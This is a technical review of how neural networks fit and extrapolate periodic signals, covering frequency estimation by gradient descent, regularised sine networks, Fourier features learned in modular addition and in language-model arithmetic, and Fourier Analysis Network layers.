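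Their experiment is also weak evidence about ordinary signals. A ReLU network trained on a sawtooth wave never got its error below 1/12, the error of a constant prediction. But the training set had only 1,000 random samples between −100 and 100, so even the slowest nonconstant wave, with $a=1$, had 200 cycles and about five samples per cycle. Each batch contained all 1,000 samples, so 100 passes through the data gave only 100 steps of gradient descent.

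### A complex number in place of a sine

If the ripples come from the sharp end of the window, a wave that fades out before the end should avoid them. A method by Hayes, Saitis and Fazekas (2022), in *Sinusoidal Frequency Estimation by Gradient Descent*, makes this possible. They replace the sine with the real part of a power of a complex number $z$:

$$s_n(z)=\mathrm{Re}(z^n)=|z|^n\cos(n\theta).$$

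Here $n$ is the sample index, and the angle $\theta$ of $z$ is the frequency. The wave keeps a constant amplitude if $|z|=1$ and decays if $|z|<1$. Training adjusts the real and imaginary parts of $z$, which changes the frequency and the decay together.

Suppose $|z|=r<1$ and the signal is long enough for the wave to die away completely. Summed over the samples, the product of this wave and a target $\cos(\omega^*n)$ is about

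$$\frac12\cdot\frac{1-r\cos\delta}{1-2r\cos\delta+r^2},\qquad\delta=\theta-\omega^*.$$

This falls steadily as $\delta$ goes from 0 to $\pi$, so the slope points towards the true frequency everywhere in that range. In effect, a quickly fading wave is compared with only a short stretch of the target, which gives the loss a wide valley. As the angle approaches the true frequency, a longer-lasting wave fits better, and $z$ moves back towards $|z|=1$.

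Hayes and colleagues tested the method on signals of 4,096 samples, with frequencies from $0.1\pi$ to $0.9\pi$ per sample. For an ordinary sine, the valley would take up about one eight-hundredth of that range. They fitted single waves at 2,000 combinations of frequency and noise level, from ten random starting points. When the loss was the squared error of the signal itself, accuracy approached that of established estimators that do not use gradient descent. When the loss was the squared error of the spectrum's magnitudes, the average error stopped falling at low noise but the median continued to fall, which means a minority of fits remained poor.

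They also fitted mixtures of 2, 8 and 32 waves with unknown amplitudes. The complex version beat ordinary sine waves every time. In the runs they plotted, the ordinary version's error barely fell in 100,000 steps, while the complex version matched the waves one after another. The complex version did slightly worse with more waves, apparently because several model waves sometimes merged to match a single loud one and left a quieter one unmatched.

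Every target in these tests started at the peak of its cycle, as the complex version also does, so the method did not have to find an unknown phase. Extrapolation also requires discarding the decay after training. With $|z|=0.9999$, for example, the wave still has 66% of its height after 4,096 samples but less than 2% after ten times as many. Hayes and colleagues discard the decay by reading the frequency from the angle of $z$ and then recalculating the amplitudes for steady waves.

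### Changing how the error is measured

Another approach keeps the sine wave and changes the loss, which in audio research usually compares spectrograms. In *I'm Sorry for Your Loss*, Turian and Henry (2020) tested how often the gradient of such a loss pointed towards the true pitch of a pure tone, where guessing would be right half the time. The gradient was right in 62% of 1,000 trials with an ordinary spectrogram and in 77% with a combination of spectrograms at six time scales. Comparing the combined loss at two pitches six semitones apart gave the right direction in 98% of trials. The loss was therefore informative across large pitch differences, but its local slope, which is all that gradient descent uses, was often misleading.

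These losses are limited because they compare strengths at each frequency separately. If the target is a tone at 4,000 hertz, predictions of 4,500 and 5,000 hertz are about equally wrong, because neither overlaps with it. In *Unsupervised Harmonic Parameter Estimation Using Differentiable DSP and Spectral Optimal Transport*, Torres, Peeters and Richard (2023) instead measured how far the energy in one spectrum must move along the frequency axis to match the other. By this measure, 4,500 hertz is half as far from the target as 5,000.

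A small network was trained to estimate the base frequency and harmonic amplitudes of 4,000 synthetic sounds. The model adjusts only the base frequency and sets the other frequencies at whole-number multiples of it, so the harmonics keep the correct ratios even when the base frequency is wrong. The table gives the percentage of frequency estimates within half a semitone of the true value over five training runs.

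| Loss | Mean accuracy | Median accuracy | Mean accuracy, ignoring octaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrograms at six scales | 20.2% | 0.2% | 26.9% |
| Energy movement added | 75.0% | 99.7% | 99.2% |
| Energy movement added, no frequency cutoff | 23.7% | 20.0% | 46.0% |

The new loss made most runs almost perfect, but the result still depended on the initial weights and on a cutoff that ignores surplus high-frequency energy in the network's output. Most of the remaining errors were whole octaves, and the estimates were too low on average. An estimate one octave too low doubles the period, and the model can still represent the sound with that longer period.

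### Regularised sine networks

Robin and colleagues kept both the sine and the squared error and changed the starting weights and the penalty. Their network has one hidden layer and computes

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[a_i\sin(\omega_ix)+b_i\cos(\omega_ix)\right].$$

Unit $i$ has the amplitude $r_i=\sqrt{a_i^2+b_i^2}$. In the plain version, all three sets of weights start as random draws from normal distributions. This causes two problems. High frequencies are rare at the start, so a unit's frequency may have to change a lot to reach one. After training, many units keep small amplitudes at unrelated frequencies, so the output does not repeat outside the training window.

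The modified network starts with evenly spaced frequencies, $\omega_i=i\pi/R$, so every true frequency in the covered range has a unit within $\pi/(2R)$, well inside the valley. A single unit at that distance, with its best amplitude, has an error below 0.1. SIREN also needs high frequencies at the start, but gets them by multiplying random weights by a constant.

Each unit's amplitude starts at zero, which makes the gradient for its frequency zero too, so the amplitudes begin to grow before the frequencies move. For the target $\cos(2x+\pi/12)$ with $R=10$, the nearest starting frequencies are 1.88 and 2.20. By the calculation above, the amplitudes of these two units initially grow at relative speeds of about 0.95 and 0.84, compared with 0.39 and 0.21 for the next two. The frequencies then have to move, because they all start as harmonics of a wave with period $2R$. If they stayed fixed,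 the output would repeat every 20 units of $x$, whatever the target's period.

The remaining difficulty is that several neighbouring units grow together and split the wave's amplitude between them. Gradient descent tends to produce this result because ten units with an amplitude of 0.1 have a smaller sum of squared amplitudes than one unit with an amplitude of 1. When the starting frequencies are closely spaced, the network's output comes to resemble a wave that is zero outside the training window.

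Even two units are enough to spoil a distant forecast, as in the earlier example with frequencies 0.9 and 1.1. The average of $\cos(1.99x)$ and $\cos(2.01x)$ differs from $\cos(2x)$ by at most 0.005 between 0 and 10, but its amplitude falls to zero after 50 periods, and after 100 its sign is the opposite of $\cos(2x)$.

The usual remedy for too many active units is an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the amplitudes, $\sum_ir_i$, to the loss. It removes units that contribute little, but it cannot choose between two units at nearly the same frequency. Amplitudes of 1 and 1 have the same total as 2 and 0. Robin and colleagues use

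$$P=-\sum_i e^{-r_i}$$

instead, apart from a tiny constant that keeps the formula differentiable at zero. For amplitudes of 1 and 1, $P$ is −0.74, and for 2 and 0 it is −1.14, so the penalty favours a single unit. It depends on $a_i$ and $b_i$ only through $r_i$, because penalising them separately would favour certain phases.

The penalty's weight decays as $e^{-t/10}$ over the training time $t$. The penalty therefore mainly affects the early stages, when the units compete to fit the wave, and then becomes negligible, so training can finish at a minimum of the data error alone.

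On the single cosine, the modified network's error beyond 100 periods was several orders of magnitude below that of the competing networks, including ReLU, tanh and Snake. This requires a very accurate frequency, because an error of only about 0.02% in the frequency produces a mean squared error of 0.01 after 100 periods. However, the 1,000 training samples had no noise.

A second target had 25 harmonics, with frequencies from 2 to 50. The modified network was still the most accurate, but its error grew with distance. Each unit learns its own frequency, so the frequencies are only approximately whole-number multiples of the lowest one. The harmonics slowly drift relative to one another, and the shape of the pattern changes as well as its timing. The harmonics in the model of Torres and colleagues cannot drift this way, because that model learns only the base frequency.

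### Searching first and descending afterwards

A periodogram finds the right valley by brute force. In its least-squares form, it fits a wave at each trial frequency and records how much the fit reduces the error. For the single wave at the start of this section, this reduction is proportional to $\mathrm{sinc}^2(u)$, which is the error curve turned upside down. VanderPlas recommends at least five trial frequencies per peak, or $5Rf_{\max}$ in total, where $f_{\max}$ is the highest frequency in cycles per unit of input. With a window of $R = 10$ and angular frequencies up to 15, about 120 trials are enough, and each requires fitting only two amplitudes.

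Robin and colleagues compared their network with a periodogram on single noisy waves. The network took about 13 minutes to estimate a frequency from 100 samples and 20 minutes from 1,000. The periodogram took less than a second, making it at least several hundred times faster, though they did not control the timing conditions carefully. They present the network as proof that gradient descent can recover a periodic signal rather than as a tool for realistic tasks.

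Newer estimators use gradient descent only after a search. Gradient-MUSIC, which Fannjiang, Li and Liao (2025) introduced in *Optimality of Gradient-MUSIC for Spectral Estimation*, uses regularly spaced samples to build a function whose lowest minima lie near the true frequencies. It evaluates this function on a coarse grid of about six points per $2\pi/R$ and runs gradient descent from the promising points. Fannjiang and colleagues prove that this finds all the frequencies if the noise is small enough and the frequencies are far enough apart. No method can do better in the worst case by more than a constant factor. The number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of frequencies if ordinary least squares is used from random starting points instead. *Multidimensional Gradient-MUSIC* (2026) extends the method to several inputs and proves that each step of gradient descent from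 a suitable grid point removes at least a fifteenth of the remaining distance to the minimum.

The spacing condition requires any two frequencies to differ by at least eight cycles over the window. Neighbouring harmonics differ by one cycle per period, so a pattern with a full set of harmonics needs at least eight periods of data for the guarantee to apply, even though two periods are in principle enough to identify a noiseless pattern.

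Combining search with refinement remains standard for other kinds of error too. *Least Absolute Deviations Estimation for Sinusoidal Models* (2026) minimises absolute errors instead of squared ones. Finding the amplitudes for a fixed frequency is a convex problem, so it has no false minima. The method still finds the frequency by grid search followed by local refinement.

A designer can use the resulting estimate as the starting frequency of a sine unit or as the fixed period of an input map. But the search can choose the wrong peak. VanderPlas simulated 1,000 periodic stars, each with 60 noisy observations made within a few hours of midnight over 180 nights. The highest peak matched the true period in fewer than half the cases. In about 36% it was off by a whole number of cycles per day, because such frequencies fit observations taken at about the same time each night almost equally well.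 In about another 15% it belonged to the second harmonic or one of its aliases.

Gradient descent cannot correct these mistakes, because the false frequencies fit the data almost as well as the true one. VanderPlas suggests checking for peaks at a half and a third of the chosen frequency and at one or two cycles per day on either side, then fitting a more detailed model at each of the best candidates. This can still give the wrong answer when the data are noisy.

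## Modular addition: networks that build their own Fourier features, 2022 to 2026

An unknown frequency is easier to find if only a few are possible, as in modular addition, which adds whole numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number $p$. On a twelve-hour clock, where $p=12$, a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1. Each hour turns the hour hand by 30 degrees, so adding hours means adding angles.

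Ordinary networks can learn the same method without sine units. Ziming Liu and others observed in 2022 that small Transformers generalise on modular addition when they learn to represent the numbers as points on a circle, as Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) recount in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*.

### How one network adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the method in detail in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer Transformer with ReLU units to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network received each number only as a label, with no indication that 6 comes after 5. It soon answered every training pair correctly, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about the 10,000th pass through the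 data, when it rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

A Transformer stores an embedding for each label, which is a list of numbers that training adjusts. Nanda and colleagues took the values at each position in these lists, in order from label 0 to label 112, and calculated their frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had noticeable strength. The later layers used five of these, with 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 cycles over the 113 numbers. For a frequency with $k$ cycles, the number $a$ has the angle $wa$, where $w=2\pi k/113$. The network adds two angles by multiplying sines and cosines:

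$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\cos wb+\cos wa\sin wb.$$

Each possible answer $c$ then gets a score of approximately

$$\sum_k\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113},$$

with slightly different weights on the five terms. All five cosines equal 1 at the correct remainder. A single frequency would leave almost no gap between the correct answer and its closest rival. With $k=14$, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because $14\times8$ is one less than 113. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores 2.6.

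This formula explains 95% of the variance in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed all other frequencies from the scores, the network's loss fell by 70%. When they instead removed the five sines and cosines from the last hidden layer, the network did worse than random guessing.

The frequencies developed long before accuracy on new pairs rose. The network memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 passes and built the five frequencies between passes 1,400 and 9,400. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on new pairs rose sharply. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the networks never generalised.

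### Clocks and pizzas

ReLU units do not multiply, so the network needs another way to combine the angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found two ways in networks trained with $p=59$. One network multiplied through attention, the part of a Transformer that moves information between positions in a sequence. The researchers call this method the Clock. A network they trained with constant attention used a different method, which they call the Pizza.

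The Pizza method averages the two points on the circle:

$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos wa+\cos wb\\ \sin wa+\sin wb\end{pmatrix}=\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\end{pmatrix}.$$

The average lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on $a+b$. On a clock face, the average of 1 and 5 points towards 3, and so does the average of 2 and 4. The average of 8 and 10 points towards 9, on the same line but on the opposite side of the centre, and $8+10=18$ also leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 12. The network therefore has to identify the line, whichever side the average is on. This requires an absolute value, which two ReLU units can compute as $|z|=\mathrm{ReLU}(z)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$.

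The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. For example, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums are different. Extra circles with other frequencies help because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The Pizza network answered 32.8% of pairs correctly with only one of its circles and 91.4% with three. The Clock network needed only three circles to answer every pair correctly.

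The Pizza method predicts scores with an extra factor, $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$, that the Clock method's scores lack. Zhong and colleagues isolated each of three circles in the network with constant attention and found that the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. Other networks used neither method. The number of frequencies also varies between networks. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier studies had found three to eight in one-layer Transformers and about $p/2$, which is nearly all of them, in one-layer MLPs.

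### Why training favours single frequencies

Many settings of the weights fit the addition table, most of them without clean waves. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) explain why trained networks use waves in terms of the margin, the gap between the correct answer's score and the highest score of any wrong answer. Larger weights produce larger scores, so a penalty on large weights favours solutions whose margin is large relative to the size of their weights.

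They analysed networks with one hidden layer of units that square their input. Such a unit gives the number $a$ a weight $u_a$ and the number $b$ a weight $v_b$, and computes

$$(u_a+v_b)^2=u_a^2+v_b^2+2u_av_b.$$

The last term supplies the multiplication. For each frequency, a unit's average contribution to the margin is proportional to the product of three amplitudes, those of $u$, $v$ and the output weights. The penalty limits the sum of the squared amplitudes. If a unit divides its weights equally between two frequencies, every amplitude falls by a factor of $\sqrt2$ and each product by a factor of $2\sqrt2$. The two products together are 71% as large as the original product, so a unit contributes more to the margin when it uses a single frequency.

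Morwani and colleagues prove that for any prime $p > 2$ and a network with at least $4(p-1)$ units, every maximum-margin solution has exactly one frequency in each active unit and uses all $(p-1)/2$ frequencies across the network. Their trained networks came close to such a solution. ReLU networks trained with $p=71$ behaved similarly, with about 90% of the power in a typical unit's input weights at one frequency.

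The theorem assumes that the training data contain every pair, so it explains the form of the solution but not how a network generalises from 30% of the pairs. It also predicts that a network will use all the frequencies, whereas Nanda and colleagues' Transformer used five of 56. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) says that particular features emerge through a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which parts of the network that start with favourable random weights come to dominate.

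### Why this is not extrapolation

Networks can learn modular addition even though ReLU networks fail to continue a sine wave, because in modular addition each number has its own weights. A unit's 113 input weights are the values of a curve at 113 separate points, and any such list is a sum of harmonics with period 113. Training changes the amplitudes of these harmonics but not their frequencies, so it doesn't have to find a narrow valley in the loss, and no frequency error can cause phase drift.

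When a random 30% of the pairs are used for training, each number comes first about 34 times and second about 34 times, so the test consists of new combinations of numbers that appeared in training. The network has no weights for the number 113, and any added for it would be untrained. Success at modular addition therefore does not show that an ordinary network will continue a wave along the real line. If a ReLU network receives the input as a single real number, its output still becomes a straight line once the input is far enough from zero.

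### Two sine units are enough

Huang and Li studied networks that have sine units from the start. In their task, the input is a sequence of $m$ whole numbers, or tokens, from 0 to $p-1$. The network receives only the number of times each token occurs, which is enough because the order does not affect the sum. Let $S$ be the ordinary sum of the tokens. Two sine units can find its remainder exactly:

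1. Both units give token $r$ the weight $2\pi r/p$, so the weights of all the tokens add up to the angle $2\pi S/p$. Adding $p$ to $S$ adds a full turn, which changes nothing.
2. The second unit has a bias of $\pi/2$, which turns its sine into a cosine.
3. For each possible answer $l$, the output layer multiplies the two units by $\sin(2\pi l/p)$ and $\cos(2\pi l/p)$ and adds the results. The score is

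$$\sin\frac{2\pi l}{p}\sin\frac{2\pi S}{p}+\cos\frac{2\pi l}{p}\cos\frac{2\pi S}{p}=\cos\frac{2\pi(S-l)}{p}.$$

For example, let $p=5$ and let the tokens be 3 and 4. Their sum is 7, so the angle is $7\times72=504$ degrees, which is the same as 144 degrees. The two units output 0.588 and −0.809, and the scores are as follows.

| Answer $l$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 |

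The highest score belongs to 2, the remainder when 7 is divided by 5. The same two units work for sequences of any length. Without a bias, two units are still enough for any one length $m$, because the second unit can add $\pi/(2m)$ to each token's weight, which adds up to $\pi/2$ over the $m$ tokens. Huang and Li also give a network without biases that covers all lengths at once with about $p/2$ units. If $p$ is odd, it fails only when the remainder is 0, because every sine is then zero and all the answers tie.

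The gap between the best and second-best scores in the two-unit network is $1-\cos(2\pi/p)$. It is 0.69 for $p=5$ but only 0.002 for $p=97$, so the weights must be more precise when $p$ is large.

### Limits of ReLU networks

A ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases needs more units as the sequence grows. Huang and Li prove that exact answers at length $m$ require at least

$$d\ge\frac{m-p}{p+2}$$

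hidden units. The proof starts with a sequence of $m$ zeros and changes them to ones, one at a time. The correct answer then changes at every step. Along this path, each unit adds at most one kink to the scores, so the path has at most $d+1$ stretches on which all the scores are straight lines. On each stretch, the difference between the scores of two successive answers can change sign only once. There are $p$ pairs of successive answers, which allows at most $p(d+1)$ changes of answer. The kinks themselves can account for at most $2d$ more steps. Therefore $m\le p(d+1)+2d$, which rearranges to the bound. With $p=5$ and 100 tokens, the network needs at least 14 units.

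The second theorem is that no such network, however wide, can be exactly right at two lengths that leave different remainders after division by $p$. For example, when $p=5$, the network receives $1+1$ as a count of 2 and $1+1+1$ as a count of 3, so the second input is 1.5 times the first. Without biases, all the scores are also 1.5 times as large, so the same answer scores highest for both inputs. The correct answers are 2 and 3, so the network gets at least one wrong.

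### How many examples the networks need

A network that can represent the rule might still fit the training data in some other way. Huang and Li prove that this becomes unlikely with enough data if the sine network has a small, fixed number of units. Any such network that fits all $n$ training examples has an error rate of at most about $\sqrt{p/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to $p$. The bound relies on the inputs being whole numbers in a limited range, because a single sine has infinite capacity when its inputs are unlimited.

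This is nearly the best possible result for a learner that starts without a mapping from labels to remainders, because it can match a label to a remainder only after seeing an example with that remainder. With $p=97$ and 200 random examples, about 12 remainders will typically not have appeared.

For both sine and ReLU networks with $d$ units, the required number of examples is roughly proportional to $dp$. Sine's advantage in this analysis is that two units are always enough, but the theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent can train a network with only two. In the experiments, narrower sine networks generalised better until they became too narrow to train.

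For very wide networks, Huang and Li use margins to derive bounds that do not depend on width. With only three tokens, the bound for ReLU is larger by a factor of more than half a million. They attribute this factor to their proof method, since trained ReLU networks had much larger margins than the proof assumes.

### Longer sequences and Transformers

To test length extrapolation, Huang and Li trained networks with 1,024 hidden units on sequences of 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 13 and 19 tokens and tested them on sequences of up to 811. They used $p=53$ and $p=97$, with between 1,000 and 64,000 training examples. With 8,000 examples or more, the sine networks had perfect accuracy at the training lengths and almost perfect accuracy on far longer sequences. The ReLU networks performed poorly even at the training lengths and fell to chance (about 1% for $p=97$) on longer sequences.

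Here the sine networks do continue a wave beyond the training data. With $p=97$, a typical sum is about 900 for 19 tokens and about 39,000 for 811. Errors in the weights add up along the sequence, much like phase drift. In the two-unit network, an average error of 0.00004 radians per token would be enough to change the answer at length 811. Wider networks can tolerate larger errors by combining several frequencies.

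The theorems explain only part of the ReLU networks' failure. For $p=97$ and 811 tokens, the width bound requires 8 units, and these networks had 1,024. The theorem about two lengths rules out perfect accuracy, but the conflicting inputs can be rare. Between lengths 2 and 3, they are only the sequences that repeat a single token, or about 1% of the pairs. The failure must therefore come largely from the solutions that training reaches. Huang and Li tested biases only in the sine networks, where the biases made performance on long sequences less sensitive to weight decay. Each accuracy in the comparison between sine and ReLU networks is the best from seven weight-decay settings, so the comparison shows what a well-chosen setting can achieve.

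The training method matters too. In tests with three tokens, sine networks beat ReLU networks under both Adam and plain gradient descent on small batches. With gradient descent, however, the sine networks improved much more slowly after fitting the training data and never became as accurate as they did with Adam.

Huang and Li also trained one-layer Transformers to add three numbers with $p=97$, using 4,000 to 24,000 examples. Transformers with sine units needed substantially less data to reach high accuracy on new examples than those with ReLU or GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. All the sequences had the same length, so this experiment did not test extrapolation to other lengths.

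### Addition in language models

Ordinary addition also involves remainders, because the last digit of a sum is its remainder after division by 10. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, to add numbers up to 260. It answered 99.74% of new questions correctly. Its number embeddings and layer outputs contained strong waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, all harmonics of period 10. The layer outputs also contained much slower waves. For $15+93$, the slow waves favour numbers near 108, the wave with period 2 favours even numbers, and the wave with period 10 favours numbers that end in 8.

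Zhou and colleagues checked that the model depends on these waves by removing them from its two kinds of layer. The table shows the model's accuracy after the removal.

| Waves removed | From attention layers | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without slow waves in the MLP layers, the answers were often off by 10, 50 or 100, which left the last digit correct. Without fast waves in the attention layers, the errors were smaller than 6.

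The fast waves came from the model's earlier training on ordinary text. The same network trained on addition alone had no such waves and reached 94.44% accuracy. A smaller model, GPT-2-small, reached only 53.95% from random weights. Zhou and colleagues gave it number embeddings from a model trained on text, which acted as Fourier features that nobody had designed. With those embeddings kept fixed, GPT-2-small reached 100%.

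Kantamneni and Tegmark examined three larger models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They describe the representation of a number $a$ as a generalised helix, which combines a straight line in $a$ with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. To test this in GPT-J, they ran the model on one sum, replaced its internal representation of the first number with the helix for a different number, and measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. The score rose by 7.21 with the helix, 8.34 with the model's own representation of the new number, and 3.09 with a polynomial with as many terms as the helix. In GPT-J, attention layers bring the two helices together, and MLP layers combine them into the helix for the sum, as in the Clock method.

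The helix worked less well on some other tasks. For multiplication by 1.5, the rise was 5.16 with the helix and 7.86 with the model's own representation, so the model probably uses additional structure for that task.

### Fixed frequencies for numbers

In 2025, Tianyi Zhou and others built these waves into a model's input with FoNE (Fourier Number Embedding). Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* that FoNE represents each number, however long, as one token, encoded by sines and cosines whose periods are powers of 10. The model outputs a number in the same form, and a decoder reads off each digit by finding the closest match among the encodings of 0 to 9.

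Addition then requires only rotation. On the circle with period 10, the number 47 is at 252 degrees and 85 is at 180. These add up to 432 degrees, which is equivalent to 72 degrees, the position of 2, and 2 is the last digit of 47 + 85 = 132. On the circle with period 100, the angles 169.2 and 306 add up to 115.2 degrees after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 32. The angles on each circle are added separately, so there is no need to carry digits. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites FoNE as evidence that fixed Fourier features improve the learning of arithmetic.

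Multiplication has no such shortcut. Kreitner and colleagues prove that a network must combine information from many circles to find even one circle's angle for a product, and that the whole calculation is as complex as multiplying two polynomials. They propose encoding numbers by their binary digits instead, and report that small language models then learn basic arithmetic almost perfectly. Because the period of decimal digits is known in advance, FoNE avoids the risk of choosing a wrong frequency, but its features still suit some operations better than others.

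### Periodic patterns without usable remainders

Strong waves in a model's embeddings do not prove that the model can use them. Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, in older word embeddings, and even in a count of how often each number appears in text. They also tested whether a linear classifier could read a number's last digit from its embedding, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect accuracy. The classifier scored 85 on embeddings from a Transformer with 300 million weights. It did no better than guessing on embeddings from an LSTM trained on the same text, although the LSTM had a stronger wave with period 10.

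The two results are compatible because the wave reflects only the average embedding of the numbers that share a last digit. If the individual embeddings vary widely around these averages, the groups overlap and the classifier cannot separate them. This is a reason to rely more on interventions, like those of Nanda et al. and Zhou et al., than on the frequencies alone.

Fu and colleagues also changed the Transformer's training text to find out where the usable structure comes from. The peaks remained in every version, but the scores for the last digit did not.

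| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77.2 |
| At most one number in each sequence | 45.0 |
| Sequences only two tokens long | 40.6 |
| Numbers exchanged between sequences | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced at random, with the same overall frequencies | About 0 |

The model therefore learns the last digit partly from the words around a number and partly from other numbers nearby.

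Training on arithmetic can also produce the structure, depending on how the model splits numbers into tokens. Fu and colleagues trained Transformers only on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, split into tokens of up to three digits, and the last digit became almost perfectly readable. With this split, each token of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, apart from a possible carry. When every number and every sum fitted into a single token, the task involved no remainders, and the scores stayed near chance. The results also depended on the number base. Training in base 15 produced readable remainders for 3, 5 and 15, but training in base 16 produced none.

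These decimal features are widespread. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found that six models from three families represent numbers in ordinary sentences with wave-like patterns throughout their layers. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama uses decimal features even for cyclic concepts, where one might expect a period of 7 for weekdays or 12 for months. The study located features with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 using only addition problems, and changing those features also steered the model's answers to questions about cyclic concepts.

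## Sine and cosine units in general-purpose networks, 2024 to 2026

Language models develop wave-like features for numbers without having sines built in. Since 2024, Yihong Dong and colleagues, based mainly at Peking University, have argued that general-purpose networks would learn better with sines built in. Their design, the Fourier Analysis Network (FAN), is meant to replace the MLP in any task, periodic or not. They described it in *FAN*, which they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Later researchers agree that sine units can help but dispute whether the benefit is related to repetition.

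### Three kinds of unit in one layer

A FAN layer applies cosine, sine and an ordinary activation $\sigma$ side by side and joins the results into one list:

$$\phi(x)=\left[\cos(W_px),\ \sin(W_px),\ \sigma(Wx+b)\right].$$

By default, a quarter of the outputs are cosines, a quarter are sines and half come from ordinary units, usually GELU. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights, including the frequencies in $W_p$. If $W_p$ is zero, the sines and cosines are constant and the layer works like an MLP layer.

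Each cosine in a FAN layer shares its weights with a sine, so the layer needs about a quarter fewer parameters than an MLP layer of the same size. With 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, an MLP layer has 1,049,600 parameters and a FAN layer has 786,944. The saving makes only large layers faster. At this size, the FAN layer took 0.128 milliseconds and the MLP layer 0.064, but with 8,192 inputs and outputs, the FAN layer took 0.704 milliseconds and the MLP layer 0.938.

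The sines and cosines have no biases, so they cannot shift their own phases. The next layer shifts the phase by weighting the sines and cosines, since $a\cos\omega x+b\sin\omega x$ is a wave whose phase depends on $a$ and $b$. *SEMamba++* (2026), which uses FAN layers to restore damaged speech, therefore notes that at least one linear layer must follow them. *Physics informed wavelet Fourier representation for multiscale fluid dynamics* (2026) adds trainable biases inside the sines and cosines, along with extra coefficients.

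Every FAN layer includes ordinary units that pass information forward alongside the sines and cosines. Dong's group added them because of a problem they saw in stacking Fourier series. If every layer computes sines and cosines and then a weighted sum of them, the last layer's weighted sum supplies the Fourier coefficients, and the earlier layers only change the inputs to the last sines and cosines. Extra layers therefore add no capacity to fit the coefficients.

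### Periodic functions outside the training window

In the periodic tests, the input was a single number $x$, and the training data had 10,000 points per cycle. FAN had three layers with a hidden width of 2,048. The comparison models were an MLP, a 12-layer Transformer and a KAN, which learns a separate curve for each connection. In the published plots, FAN follows the targets inside and outside the training window, while the others fail outside it. But the plots do not show the error at each distance from the window, so readers cannot tell from them how quickly FAN's phase drifts.

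One of the harder targets was

$$y=e^{\sin^2(\pi x)+\cos x+(x\bmod 3)-1}.$$

The first term in the exponent has period 1, the second $2\pi$ and the third 3. Because $2\pi$ is not a rational multiple of 3, the whole function never repeats exactly. A network with several independent frequencies can approximate it, but one with a single fixed period could not continue it.

Dong's group also tested an MLP with the wrong fixed frequency. They gave it the inputs $\sin x$ and $\cos x$, which repeat every $2\pi$, and trained it on $x\bmod5$, which repeats every 5. After 200 passes through the data, its loss was 2.08, compared with 0.17 for FAN. If the loss is the mean squared error, a constant prediction would score about the same, since the variance of $x\bmod5$ is $25/12$, or about 2.083, so the MLP had learned nothing useful, much like the tide model with a 12-hour period. The comparison favours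 learned frequencies over wrong ones, but it does not include a network with the correct period of 5.

### Forecasts, reviews and photographs

To test forecasting, the group replaced the MLP layers in a Transformer with FAN layers. The model read 96 past values and predicted between 96 and 720 future ones on data about weather, exchange rates, road traffic and electrical transformers. The average squared error fell 15.6%, from 0.994 to 0.839. Rescaling each input series to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 greatly improved both models and reduced the gain from FAN layers to 8.2%.

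Most of that smaller gain comes from one of the 20 combinations of dataset and forecast length. On exchange rates 720 steps ahead, the error fell from 1.740 to 1.060. Without this case, the average gain is 2.4%. Exchange rates have no obvious period. The gain was only 1.7% on traffic, which has strong daily and weekly cycles. If FAN's advantage came from modelling repetition, one would expect a larger gain on traffic than on exchange rates.

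*FAN* uses the term language modelling for its test of sentiment classification, the task of labelling a review or message as positive or negative. After training on one set of film reviews, the Transformer with FAN layers was 81.5% accurate on new reviews from the same set, and the standard Transformer was 81.2% accurate. On Amazon reviews, which neither model had seen in training, the FAN version was 77.6% accurate and the standard version 71.6%. The FAN version also had 14 million fewer weights.

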